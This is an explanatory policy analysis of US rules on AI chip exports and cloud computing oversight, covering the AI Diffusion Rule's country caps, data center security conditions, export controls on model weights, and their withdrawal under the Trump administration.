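On December 19, 2024, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before their release, and its section on oversight also covered advanced chips and cloud infrastructure. Cloud providers would have had to apply know-your-customer standards to transactions with foreigners, according to FedScoop. A law would have given these checks a firmer legal basis than an emergency order could, and Congress could have included an exception to the Stored Communications Act. But the bill expired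 when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer revived the idea in a narrower draft bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require American cloud companies to find out whether "specified foreign entities" are using data centers in the United States to train AI models.

The states moved away from regulating cloud providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties on cluster operators. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also regulate large frontier developers, and neither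 appears to put duties on companies for renting out computing power. Google and Microsoft may have to comply with these laws because of the models they develop, but they do not have to tell any of the three states who else is training on their machines.

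## The AI Diffusion Rule: conditions on data centers abroad

The 2024 proposals would have required cloud providers to monitor their customers without giving them anything in return. That fall, BIS took a different approach with data centers abroad, offering them easier access to American AI chips if they accepted security rules, inspections and regular reporting. In January 2025, BIS based the AI Diffusion Rule on this bargain and extended its chip controls worldwide.

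### Preapproved data centers

Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced AI chips to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and a large data center might need many licenses. On September 30, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that a data center in most of these countries could apply once to become a validated end user, a customer approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. A similar program already existed for companies in China and India. In its press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS said operators that met American security requirements would get "facilitated access to predictable exports."

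The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 2. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and describe its security, staff access, network and suppliers. It also had to explain how much computing power its various uses required. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would review the application, and the host government would have to give assurances that the technology would be safe. BIS expected about ten applications.

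Approved data centers had to allow inspections by American officials and report to BIS twice a year on the chips they had received, how they were using them, and their current customers "with a description of their utilization." This last requirement went further than anything in the domestic proposals, and an operator could usually have met it only by asking its customers.

### A license requirement for the whole world

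BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect the same day, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. The deadline for some of the security conditions was January 15, 2026. BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

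The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits, that gives:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so a chip that is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has nearly the same TPP at both. This avoids the ambiguity in Biden's 2023 threshold for clusters, where the number of bits changed the result by a factor of two. The license requirement began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for some very dense chips, and also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

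The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the worldwide license requirement in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mainly by the risk that chips would end up in China. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries not subject to the controls to buy them. Requiring licenses everywhere would let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going and attach conditions. The rule also added a license requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

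How much the requirement mattered depended on the country. BIS sorted countries into three groups:

- The favored group was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
- The restricted group was Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would normally refuse a license, as before.
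- The middle group was everyone else, or roughly 150 countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

A company headquartered and located in the favored group could buy chips without a license if it first signed a certification. The company had to promise that, without permission from BIS, it would not rent out the chips to any company from outside the group for training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A French cloud provider without that permission would have had to turn away an Indian developer planning a run of that size. For buyers receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter also had to send the certification to BIS.

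#### Small orders and country caps

Another exception covered small orders anywhere outside the restricted group. Each recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, get a signed statement that the buyer was within its limit, and send BIS a copy. It also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 chips. BIS counted subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent company's limit, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through them.

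BIS described this quantity as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models." That was true, but at 40 percent utilization, 1,700 H100s could do as many operations in about 57 days as DeepSeek-V3's training required. Unrelated buyers could also have pooled their allowances by renting their chips to the same customer, though each would have had a reason to ask what the customer was doing.

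A larger order from a country in the middle group needed a license, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. After that, BIS would refuse. A country could double its cap by giving the United States security assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that small orders would not count toward the cap and that the overwhelming majority of orders were small.

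The rule capped the computing power a country could import, so the number of chips allowed would have fallen as chips improved. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000. A country that used its whole allowance for B200s could have imported about 22,000.

### Universal and national validated end users

The country caps would have been tight for a large cloud company. However, chips for approved companies did not count toward the caps, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The 2025 rule split the data center program of October 2024 into two kinds of approval.

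#### One approval for many countries

A company based in the favored group could apply to become a universal validated end user. This status let it build data centers anywhere outside the restricted group under a single approval, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. BIS aimed to decide on a complete application within 30 days. Once approved, the company had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site.

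BIS instead limited where these companies could put their chips. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the limits, which applied to all the advanced AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25 percent outside the favored group
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the favored group
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

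The White House wanted these companies to expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home." The shares alone did not guarantee that, since 7 percent of a very large stock could still make a powerful cluster. Separate conditions on training addressed this.

#### One approval for each country

A company from anywhere outside the restricted group could apply to become a national validated end user. It needed a separate approval for each country and had a fixed limit in each, which rose every quarter until 2027:

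| Period | Limit per company in each country | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million TPP | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million TPP | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

These limits applied to total installed computing power, so a company could not add each quarter's figure to the last. BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

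Each approved company had its own limit, so five of them in one country could together have had 1.6 million H100s in 2027, or 32 times the basic country cap. The country cap therefore mainly restricted operators that had not accepted the security conditions, and BIS wrote that it wanted the caps to encourage them to apply for approval.

The rule was unclear about whether a national validated end user needed the backing of its host government. One passage said that the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before approving the company. Another made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility, and let BIS revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement. On the stricter reading, a company that met the security requirements could still have lost its supply of chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

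### A site in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company owns 400,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It has 320,000 in the United States, 60,000 in Germany and Japan, and 20,000 in Brazil. It has universal status and wants to open a data center on January 1, 2026 in Malaysia, which is in the middle group.

The company will buy new chips for the site, which will increase its total stock as well as the number in Malaysia. If *x* is the number of new chips, the 7 percent limit gives:

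*x* ≤ 0.07 × (400,000 + *x*)

*x* ≤ 28,000 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 30,100

The same method works for the other limits:

| Limit | Chips that already count toward it | Most new chips allowed in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent in one middle-group country | 0 | 30,100 |
| 25 percent outside the favored group | 20,000 | 106,700 |
| 50 percent outside the United States | 80,000 | 240,000 |

The company has to meet all three limits, so it can install at most about 30,100 chips in Malaysia. If it moved chips from Virginia instead of buying new ones, its total would stay the same and it could install only 28,000. Each chip in Malaysia requires more than 13 elsewhere, so to have 50,000 there, the company would need about 714,000 in total, which means buying another 264,000 for other countries. For the first chips to leave on opening day, the company also has to notify BIS by July 5, 2025.

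The same company could apparently have applied for national status in Malaysia instead, because BIS also opened national status to companies from the favored group. It could then have installed 120,000 chips in early 2026, four times as many. It would have had to give BIS a list of its customers and might have had to wait for the two governments to reach an arrangement. Universal status would have allowed more than 120,000 chips in Malaysia only if the company owned over 1.7 million.

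The White House predicted that the 7 percent share would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips." To place 200,000 H100s in a single country, a company would have needed almost 2.9 million in total. The prediction is more plausible for all middle-group countries together, because a company with 800,000 chips could have placed 200,000 of them there under the 25 percent share.

A small cloud company would have gained little from universal status. If it had 20,000 chips, it could have added about 1,500 in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit, after meeting all the security conditions. The small-order exception would have allowed it 1,700 a year without meeting those conditions.

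### What operators had to do for their chips

BIS put the conditions for both kinds of status in an appendix, Supplement No. 10. The conditions covered the building, the company and its customers. If different companies owned the chips and operated the data center, both needed approval.

#### The building and the network

The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, plus some extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to check compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed guards patrolling around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator also had to prepare for attempts to seize or tamper with the chips.

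The operator and the supplier had to agree on secure shipping before the chips arrived, keep track of who held them, and report any theft within 30 days. Worn-out chips needed secure disposal so that nobody could reuse them.

An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. This method could show that a chip supposedly in Kuala Lumpur was not in Shanghai, though it cannot give an exact address.

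#### Staff, owners and suppliers

Anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a background check. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, or for a company on the Entity List. Huawei has been on that list since 2019, so a Malaysian engineer who once worked there would have been ineligible. Former employees of other Chinese companies needed additional checks.

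The company could not have ties to the military or intelligence services of a restricted country, including through joint research. It had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and Chinese investments in it, except for stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. It also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from restricted countries. An operator in the Gulf that used both Nvidia and Huawei chips would have had to show that it could operate without Huawei's.

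#### Customers

The operator could not train a model above the controlled threshold outside the favored group without BIS's permission. It also could not rent out chips for such training to a company based outside the group, wherever the chips were. The ban covered training "in whole or in part," so splitting a run between two providers would not have made it legal. Customers could still run finished models on rented chips and fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training.

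The Malaysian site shows how an operator might have enforced this. At 40 percent utilization, its 30,100 H100s would need about 97 days to do 10^26 operations, so the operator could have concentrated on customers from outside the favored group that wanted most of the site for three months or more. A training run split between this site and a competitor's data center would still have been hard to spot.

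The operator also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for weapons programs, for the military or intelligence services of restricted countries, or for human rights abuses such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. This condition was much harder to meet, because a customer analyzing video to manage traffic might use the same number of chips in the same way as one analyzing video to track dissidents.

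The rule did not expressly bar ordinary Chinese companies from renting the chips for smaller training runs or to use finished models. The White House described the policy as stopping restricted countries from training advanced AI on chips sold abroad while still allowing general uses such as banking. Data center operators had to know their customers well enough to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones.

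#### Reports and inspections

Operators had to report the type, number and location of their chips by February 1 and August 1 each year, including any they had lost, broken or resold. A separate inventory of chips received was due on January 15 and July 15, so operators would have counted many of the same chips twice in about two weeks. They also had to monitor their own compliance, keep records for five years, let officials inspect their records and facilities, and tell BIS if they failed to meet a condition. Operators that violated the rules could lose their status and their future chips, on top of ordinary export penalties.

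BIS asked for less information about customers than it had in October 2024. Companies with national status had to list their current customers but no longer had to describe what each one was doing. Companies with universal status did not have to send a list. BIS would have known a good deal about where the chips were, but rather little about who was using Microsoft's or Google's chips. Operators still had to screen their customers, but BIS had less information with which to check that screening.

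### The case for trading chips for oversight

The bargain gave operators a reason to cooperate besides avoiding a fine. A validated operator could expand its data centers faster and plan several years ahead. It would also have wanted to keep its status because it would need new chips as the old ones became obsolete.

The Diffusion Rule was also harder for customers to avoid. Critics of the 2024 identity checks had warned that foreigners would rent from foreign providers instead. But in early 2025, those providers also needed American-designed chips, and BIS would have imposed similar conditions on them. An operator in the Gulf, for example, would have had to screen its customers much as Amazon did.

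Researchers who thought advanced AI would decide the balance of power had reason to support some control over where the chips went. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* argued that countries with the most advanced models, and the capacity to use them widely, stood to gain a significant strategic edge. The AI developer Anthropic backed the rule in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit for unreviewed orders, because smugglers could exploit the small-order exception. It also wanted middle-group countries with secure data centers to have access to more chips.

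### Burden, allies and Chinese suppliers

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) described the rule as a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that had replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries. The government would now decide where companies could deploy chips and how they had to secure them, as well as who could buy them. Perkins Coie told clients that the rule's export controls were arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued. The rule probably favored the largest cloud companies, which already dominated the market, ran FedRAMP High services for the American government, and employed export lawyers. A new operator in Poland or Chile would have had to build this compliance capacity from nothing.

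Governments objected mainly to how the rule grouped countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group, which left Poland, Portugal, Austria and 14 others under caps even though they share a single market with Germany and France. On the day BIS released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. For the favored group, BIS had chosen countries that guarded against the diversion of technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Those criteria were sensible, but any NATO ally that BIS left out was bound to feel insulted.

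The caps would also have been hard to enforce within Europe. A German company could have bought as many chips as it liked for Frankfurt, but it would have needed universal status or a license to build a large data center in Poland. Goods normally move freely between the two countries, so BIS would have had trouble noticing if the chips crossed the border.

American companies that stood to lose sales warned that the rule would help China. Ned Finkle, who ran government affairs at Nvidia, called it "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized the caps on friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. He argued that customers there would doubt they could get enough American chips in the future and would turn to Chinese suppliers.

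Whether buyers would have switched to Chinese chips depended on what China could sell them. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. A Malaysian company that rejected the American conditions in 2025 would therefore have struggled to fill a large data center with Chinese chips. Smith's argument was stronger for later years, because BIS had published no country caps for the period after 2027, and a government planning a data center for 2029 could reasonably have wanted a second supplier. The supply-chain condition made that harder, because an operator that bought Huawei's chips as a backup risked losing the status that gave it access to Nvidia's.

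## The AI Diffusion Rule: cloud training treated as an export of model weights

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with chips that companies shipped or installed abroad. A foreign developer could avoid most of these controls by renting chips in Virginia, because renting out a chip is not exporting it. BIS responded by creating a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of closed AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights. Sending such weights abroad would require a license, so a provider that rented out the chips could end up assisting an illegal export. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS abandoned enforcement before companies had to comply.

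### Why BIS controlled weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that weights are the hardest part of a model for an adversary to replace. An adversary can often copy a model's design or work out its code, but needs to run thousands of advanced chips for months to produce its own weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make weapons. Weights are easy to copy and almost impossible to recall, so BIS considered even one leak an extreme risk. It gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and permanently keeps the model's full capabilities.

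BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability and promised to consider better measures. It left out models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because companies already stored their weights worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to "significantly reduce the barriers" to threatening activities. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than the cyber emergency behind the earlier orders, so it could cover weapons and surveillance as well as hacking.

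A company based outside the United States and 18 favored allies would normally not get a license for model weights. This put Swiss and Indian companies in the same position as Chinese ones. Switzerland and India each had a cap under which their companies could buy some chips, but BIS set no similar allowance for weights.

BIS was inconsistent about who faced this presumption of denial. One passage of the preamble applied it to every application, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub repeated this, but the regulation limited it to companies based outside the favored group. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, accordingly listed a presumption of approval for favored countries.

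### From renting chips to assisting an export

BIS could make a provider responsible without treating the rental itself as an export. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. A provider rents out a cluster in the United States. This is a service and needs no license.
2. The customer uses the cluster to train a closed model with at least 10^26 operations, so the weights fall under 4E091.
3. The customer sends the weights to its parent company abroad. This is an export.
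4. The customer has no license, so the export is illegal.
5. The provider supplied the machines. If it knew about the planned export or ignored the signs, it may have aided and abetted the violation.

The last step depends on a general principle of export law, which BIS restated in May 2025. A company may not go ahead with a transaction if it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and it may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a license. BIS also publishes a list of red flags that oblige a company to look further. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which covers companies that help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the favored group.

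According to red flag 28, such help "creates a substantial risk" that the weights will go abroad without a required license and that the provider "will have aided and abetted in a violation." The provider should therefore ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to apply for one before the export.

A National Law Review article described this as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export, which effectively restricted what providers could offer Chinese companies. That reading is slightly too strong, because the customer could still explain why the weights would stay in the United States. But the red flag meant the provider could no longer take its customer's word, as BIS's general guidance normally allows when a company sees no warning signs. The provider had to resolve its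 doubts before going ahead.

Customers of cloud infrastructure services normally run the training themselves. The weights are stored on the provider's disks, but the provider may not know that they exist. BIS's account in the preamble fits this arrangement poorly, because it describes a provider that performs the training run and then transfers the weights to the customer.

The red flag was also broader than BIS's explanation of it. The preamble concerned American providers that serve the US subsidiaries of foreign companies, and Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) summarized it that way for clients. The text of the red flag also covered foreign companies that rent directly, as well as "other computing products or services" besides cloud infrastructure.

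### Two subsidiaries rent the same cluster

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and in June 2025 the California subsidiary of a Shenzhen-based company had rented 60,000 H100s in Virginia for 90 days. That would have allowed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a 4E091 model if the customer used most of them for a single run.

The provider has to find out who the customer's ultimate parent is, and the answer raises red flag 28. The provider then asks whether the customer is training one large model or several small ones, whether it will publish the weights, and where it will keep them. If the customer plans to send the weights to Shenzhen, someone has to apply for a license, which BIS will normally refuse. If the provider goes ahead anyway and the weights are exported, it will find it hard to deny that it knew about the plan.

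The customer might instead promise to keep the weights in Virginia, but American law also treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The subsidiary would need a license before a Chinese engineer on a work visa could access the weights. BIS waived this requirement only for permanent employees of companies based in the favored group.

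Staff in Shenzhen could still use the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model without receiving its weights. The Chinese parent could therefore lawfully get much of the model's benefit. It would depend on an American data center that the government might later order to end its access, but the model would already have been trained.

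The provider would also have trouble checking the promise. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the customer could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. The provider might notice the traffic, but it could not easily tell weights from other data. The transfer would also look harmless if the customer sent the weights to another American data center first.

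If the customer is instead a subsidiary of a Paris-based company, the same training run produces weights in the same category, but red flag 28 does not apply because the ultimate parent is in a favored country. The provider can go ahead without special inquiries unless it has another reason for suspicion, such as a request to copy the finished model to a partner in Shanghai.

The French company can receive the weights without a license, under the exception that Perkins Coie described for companies with a parent in the favored group. It can store them in Brazil, but not in China or another restricted country. Any facility abroad that stores them must meet security conditions from the rule on data centers, including the American FedRAMP High standard, by January 15, 2026. The exporter does not need the signed certification that BIS required for chips, and nobody has to report the transfer to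 BIS.

The provider would have to treat a subsidiary whose parent company was in Zurich much like one whose parent was in Shenzhen. The rule did not distinguish between a customer that BIS considered dangerous and one whose government was simply not on the list.

### Legal risk in place of reports

In its earlier proposal, the Department of Commerce (2024) wanted providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Red flag 28 concerned many of the same rentals but worked quite differently:

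| | 2024 reporting proposal | Red flag 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | All foreigners | Companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, outside the favored group |
| Models | Large models that could help with hacking, with a threshold to follow | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Provider's task | File a report within 15 days | Ask about exports, and make sure someone applies for a license if necessary |
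| What the government learns | Who is training and how | Nothing, unless someone applies for a license |
| What the government can stop | Nothing | The export of the weights, but not the training |
| Provider's risk | Penalties for not reporting | Penalties for assisting an illegal export |

Under the red flag, a provider that asked its questions and got satisfactory answers would not have had to file anything. That avoided many of the objections to the 2024 proposal. Providers would not have had to send the government many reports on harmless customers or certify facts they couldn't check. The Stored Communications Act would also have been less of an obstacle, since the customer could apply for its own license.

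But the provider would have had to police itself, and BIS would have had little idea how well it was doing so. A rental worth about $259 million, like the one in the example, would have given the provider a strong reason to accept a customer's plausible promise. The threat of prosecution, on the other hand, might have led some providers to refuse every large customer from outside the favored group. BIS would not have seen either decision, and it would probably have learned of a careless provider only after the weights had turned up abroad, when it could punish the provider but not recover the weights.

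### Counting the operations

For export purposes, BIS counted all the operations in a model's original training and any later training, wherever they took place. Splitting a run between two providers would therefore not keep the model out of 4E091.

BIS also explained why training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each piece of training data. A simple network uses about two to pass the data forward and four to work back through the network and adjust the weights. A provider could not use this estimate without knowing the size of the model and its data set, so it would have had to rely on chip-hours or ask the customer.

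The treatment of artificial data made even a good estimate unreliable. If more than 10 percent of the operations involved unpublished data generated by a single AI model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 44 days and does 3 × 10^25 operations. Half of the training uses unpublished text generated by a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. BIS counts both amounts, so the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26 and the new weights fall under 4E091, although the provider's hardware performed less than a third of the threshold amount. Counting this way is sensible because a developer can pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training on its output. But a provider can only learn where the data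 came from by asking.

### Models trained outside the United States

BIS also claimed control over closed models trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips that were subject to American export rules. Gibson Dunn said the claim had "breathtaking scope" because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. For example, a Swiss company that trained a model controlled under 4E091 in Zurich would apparently have needed an American license to move the weights to its own data center in Singapore, and BIS would normally have refused it.

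Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce such rules outside the United States, or that foreign developers would hear about them and submit to American licensing. The doubt is reasonable, since a file sent from Zurich to Singapore never passes through American customs. BIS had more leverage over American cloud providers, which have property and staff in the country, so red flag 28 was probably easier to enforce than the claim over foreign models.

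### Open models and the moving threshold

The control did not cover published weights, however much computing power went into training them. Export rules generally do not apply to published information, and BIS also argued that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups could use open models to study safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation programs from them. BIS knew of no open model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. The report recommended monitoring the risks and keeping the option of restricting some future open models.

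Developers could also train an open model further without bringing it under 4E091. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or more once the moving threshold had risen far enough. (BIS gave the figure as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble, but the higher number was in the regulation.)

The exclusion left a gap for cloud training. A Chinese developer that published its weights could apparently have trained a model on rented servers in Virginia, released it there and then downloaded the public weights in Beijing. This was realistic, because DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish weights. BIS had reasoned that open models were weaker partly because their developers used less computing power, but renting a large cluster would have helped a developer catch up.

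BIS planned to raise the threshold as open models improved, because it did not want to control a closed model when adversaries could download a better open one. The new threshold would be the number of operations needed to match the best open model on a range of common tests, using the most efficient published methods. It would not fall if someone found a more efficient method. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a license. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify a model.

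The formula did not quite achieve this aim, because it compared computing power instead of capability. If DeepSeek-V3 was the best open model when BIS issued the rule, the formula gave a figure about thirty times lower than 10^26 and excluded no models. An American company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model no better than DeepSeek-V3 would still have needed a license to export it. Open models could have kept improving without raising the threshold, as long as developers could match the best of them with fewer than 10^26 operations.

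## How the orders and rules were withdrawn, January 2025 to November 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department never finished either of its 2024 proposals. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but took another 18 months to remove most of it from the regulations. Trump kept his own 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, so Commerce can still write rules that make cloud providers check who those customers are.

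### Biden's order revoked, Trump's order kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the AI order, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Neither the platform nor the revocation gave a reason related to foreign customers of cloud providers.

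The revocation changed little for providers, because Commerce had no final rule when the order ended. A final rule would have stayed on the books until Commerce removed it, even after the order was revoked, though providers could have argued in court that Commerce no longer had the authority to enforce it.

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. A requirement that cloud providers report their customers' training runs was unlikely to survive such a review.

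Trump did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in 2021. That order depends on the cyber emergency declared in 2015, which lapses each year unless the president renews it. Trump has renewed it twice since returning to office. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), dated March 27, lists the 2021 order among the steps taken to address the emergency and records that Biden's order has been revoked. The White House's notice of the same name (2026) repeats both points and extends the emergency to April 1, 2027. In June 2025, Trump amended two other cybersecurity orders, including one Biden had signed in his last week in office, but left the 2021 order unchanged.

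Commerce therefore kept some of the authority behind its January 2024 proposal. As Akin noted when the comment period closed, the proposal implemented the 2021 order and only portions of the 2023 one. The parts divide as follows:

| Part of the January 2024 proposal | Order behind it | Does the order still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on a provider's own foreign customers | Trump, 2021 | Yes |
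| Bans or restrictions on foreign places and persons linked to hacking | Trump, 2021 | Yes |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers on their customers | Biden, 2023 | No |
| Reports on foreign customers' AI training | Biden, 2023 | No |

A rule based on the 2021 order alone would be of limited use for overseeing AI training. If a foreign developer rented 60,000 H100s in Virginia, the provider would record who the company was and how it paid, but Trump's order does not require a record of the number of chips or the purpose of the rental. Investigators who already suspected the developer could look up its account. But officials could not use the records to find out which foreign companies were training large models, because nothing in them would distinguish this developer from a customer renting a web server.

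If the same developer rented through a reseller in Singapore, the provider would have to identify only the reseller. Commerce might argue that it needs to reach the reseller's customers to carry out the 2021 order, since Trump had complained about resellers too. But Biden's 2023 order had a separate subsection on resellers, which suggests his lawyers doubted the 2021 order was enough.

The power to cut off customers linked to hacking also cannot be used for now, because it depends on final identity-check rules that Commerce has not issued.

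Because the emergency is still in force, Trump could bring back the training reports by signing a new order. Commerce would then have to write a rule, which it failed to complete last time.

### The two proposals that Commerce did not finish

Commerce issued no final rule from either of its 2024 proposals. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew them or stopped working on them. Either way, the proposals place no obligations on providers, but one that was not withdrawn is slightly easier to revive because the department can build on the comments it already has.

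The comment period for the January 2024 proposal closed on April 29, 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024), which left Biden's officials less than nine months to finish the rule. They do not seem to have explained publicly why they didn't.

Lack of time alone is a poor explanation for why the cloud rule was never finished. In September 2024, BIS proposed a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, and it issued the final rule by mid-January. The cloud proposal had more serious defects. Commerce could not resolve the conflict that Salgado and Litt saw with the Stored Communications Act by redrafting a definition. It also still had to set a computing threshold for the reports, and asking for comments on one would probably have delayed the rule until after the election.

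Commerce could have split off the identity checks, as trade associations had asked, and finished those first, but small hosting companies and privacy groups disliked that part most.

By the winter, BIS also had red flag 28 in the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered many of the same rentals. The red flag may have made the reports seem less urgent, although BIS did not present it as a replacement for them.

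Once Trump revoked the order behind half of the January proposal, Commerce could no longer finish the proposal as written. It could still have kept the identity checks and dropped the rest, since an agency may usually issue a narrower rule than the one it proposed. But it didn't have to, because Trump's 2021 order told it only to *propose* rules on identity checks, and it had done that.

The September 2024 proposal on American developers and computing clusters had even less time. Comments closed on October 11, 101 days before Trump took office. The proposal rested mainly on the Defense Production Act, which BIS had used for decades to survey defense suppliers. Because that authority did not depend on Biden's order, BIS could have kept sending questionnaires to the owners of large clusters. But the instruction to do so and the thresholds came from the order, and the new administration regarded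 such requirements as a burden on American AI companies.

### The press release of May 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, unlike either proposal, was already legally in effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters were due to start complying with most of it, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and would formally rescind and replace it later.

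According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said it rescinded the rule mainly because it would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

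The diplomatic complaint was clearly about the country limits. The other two complaints could apply to any part of the rule, but BIS did not single out the control on model weights or the red flag for cloud providers. On the same day, it published guidance warning companies about AI training for Chinese customers, so it was still concerned about who rented the chips.

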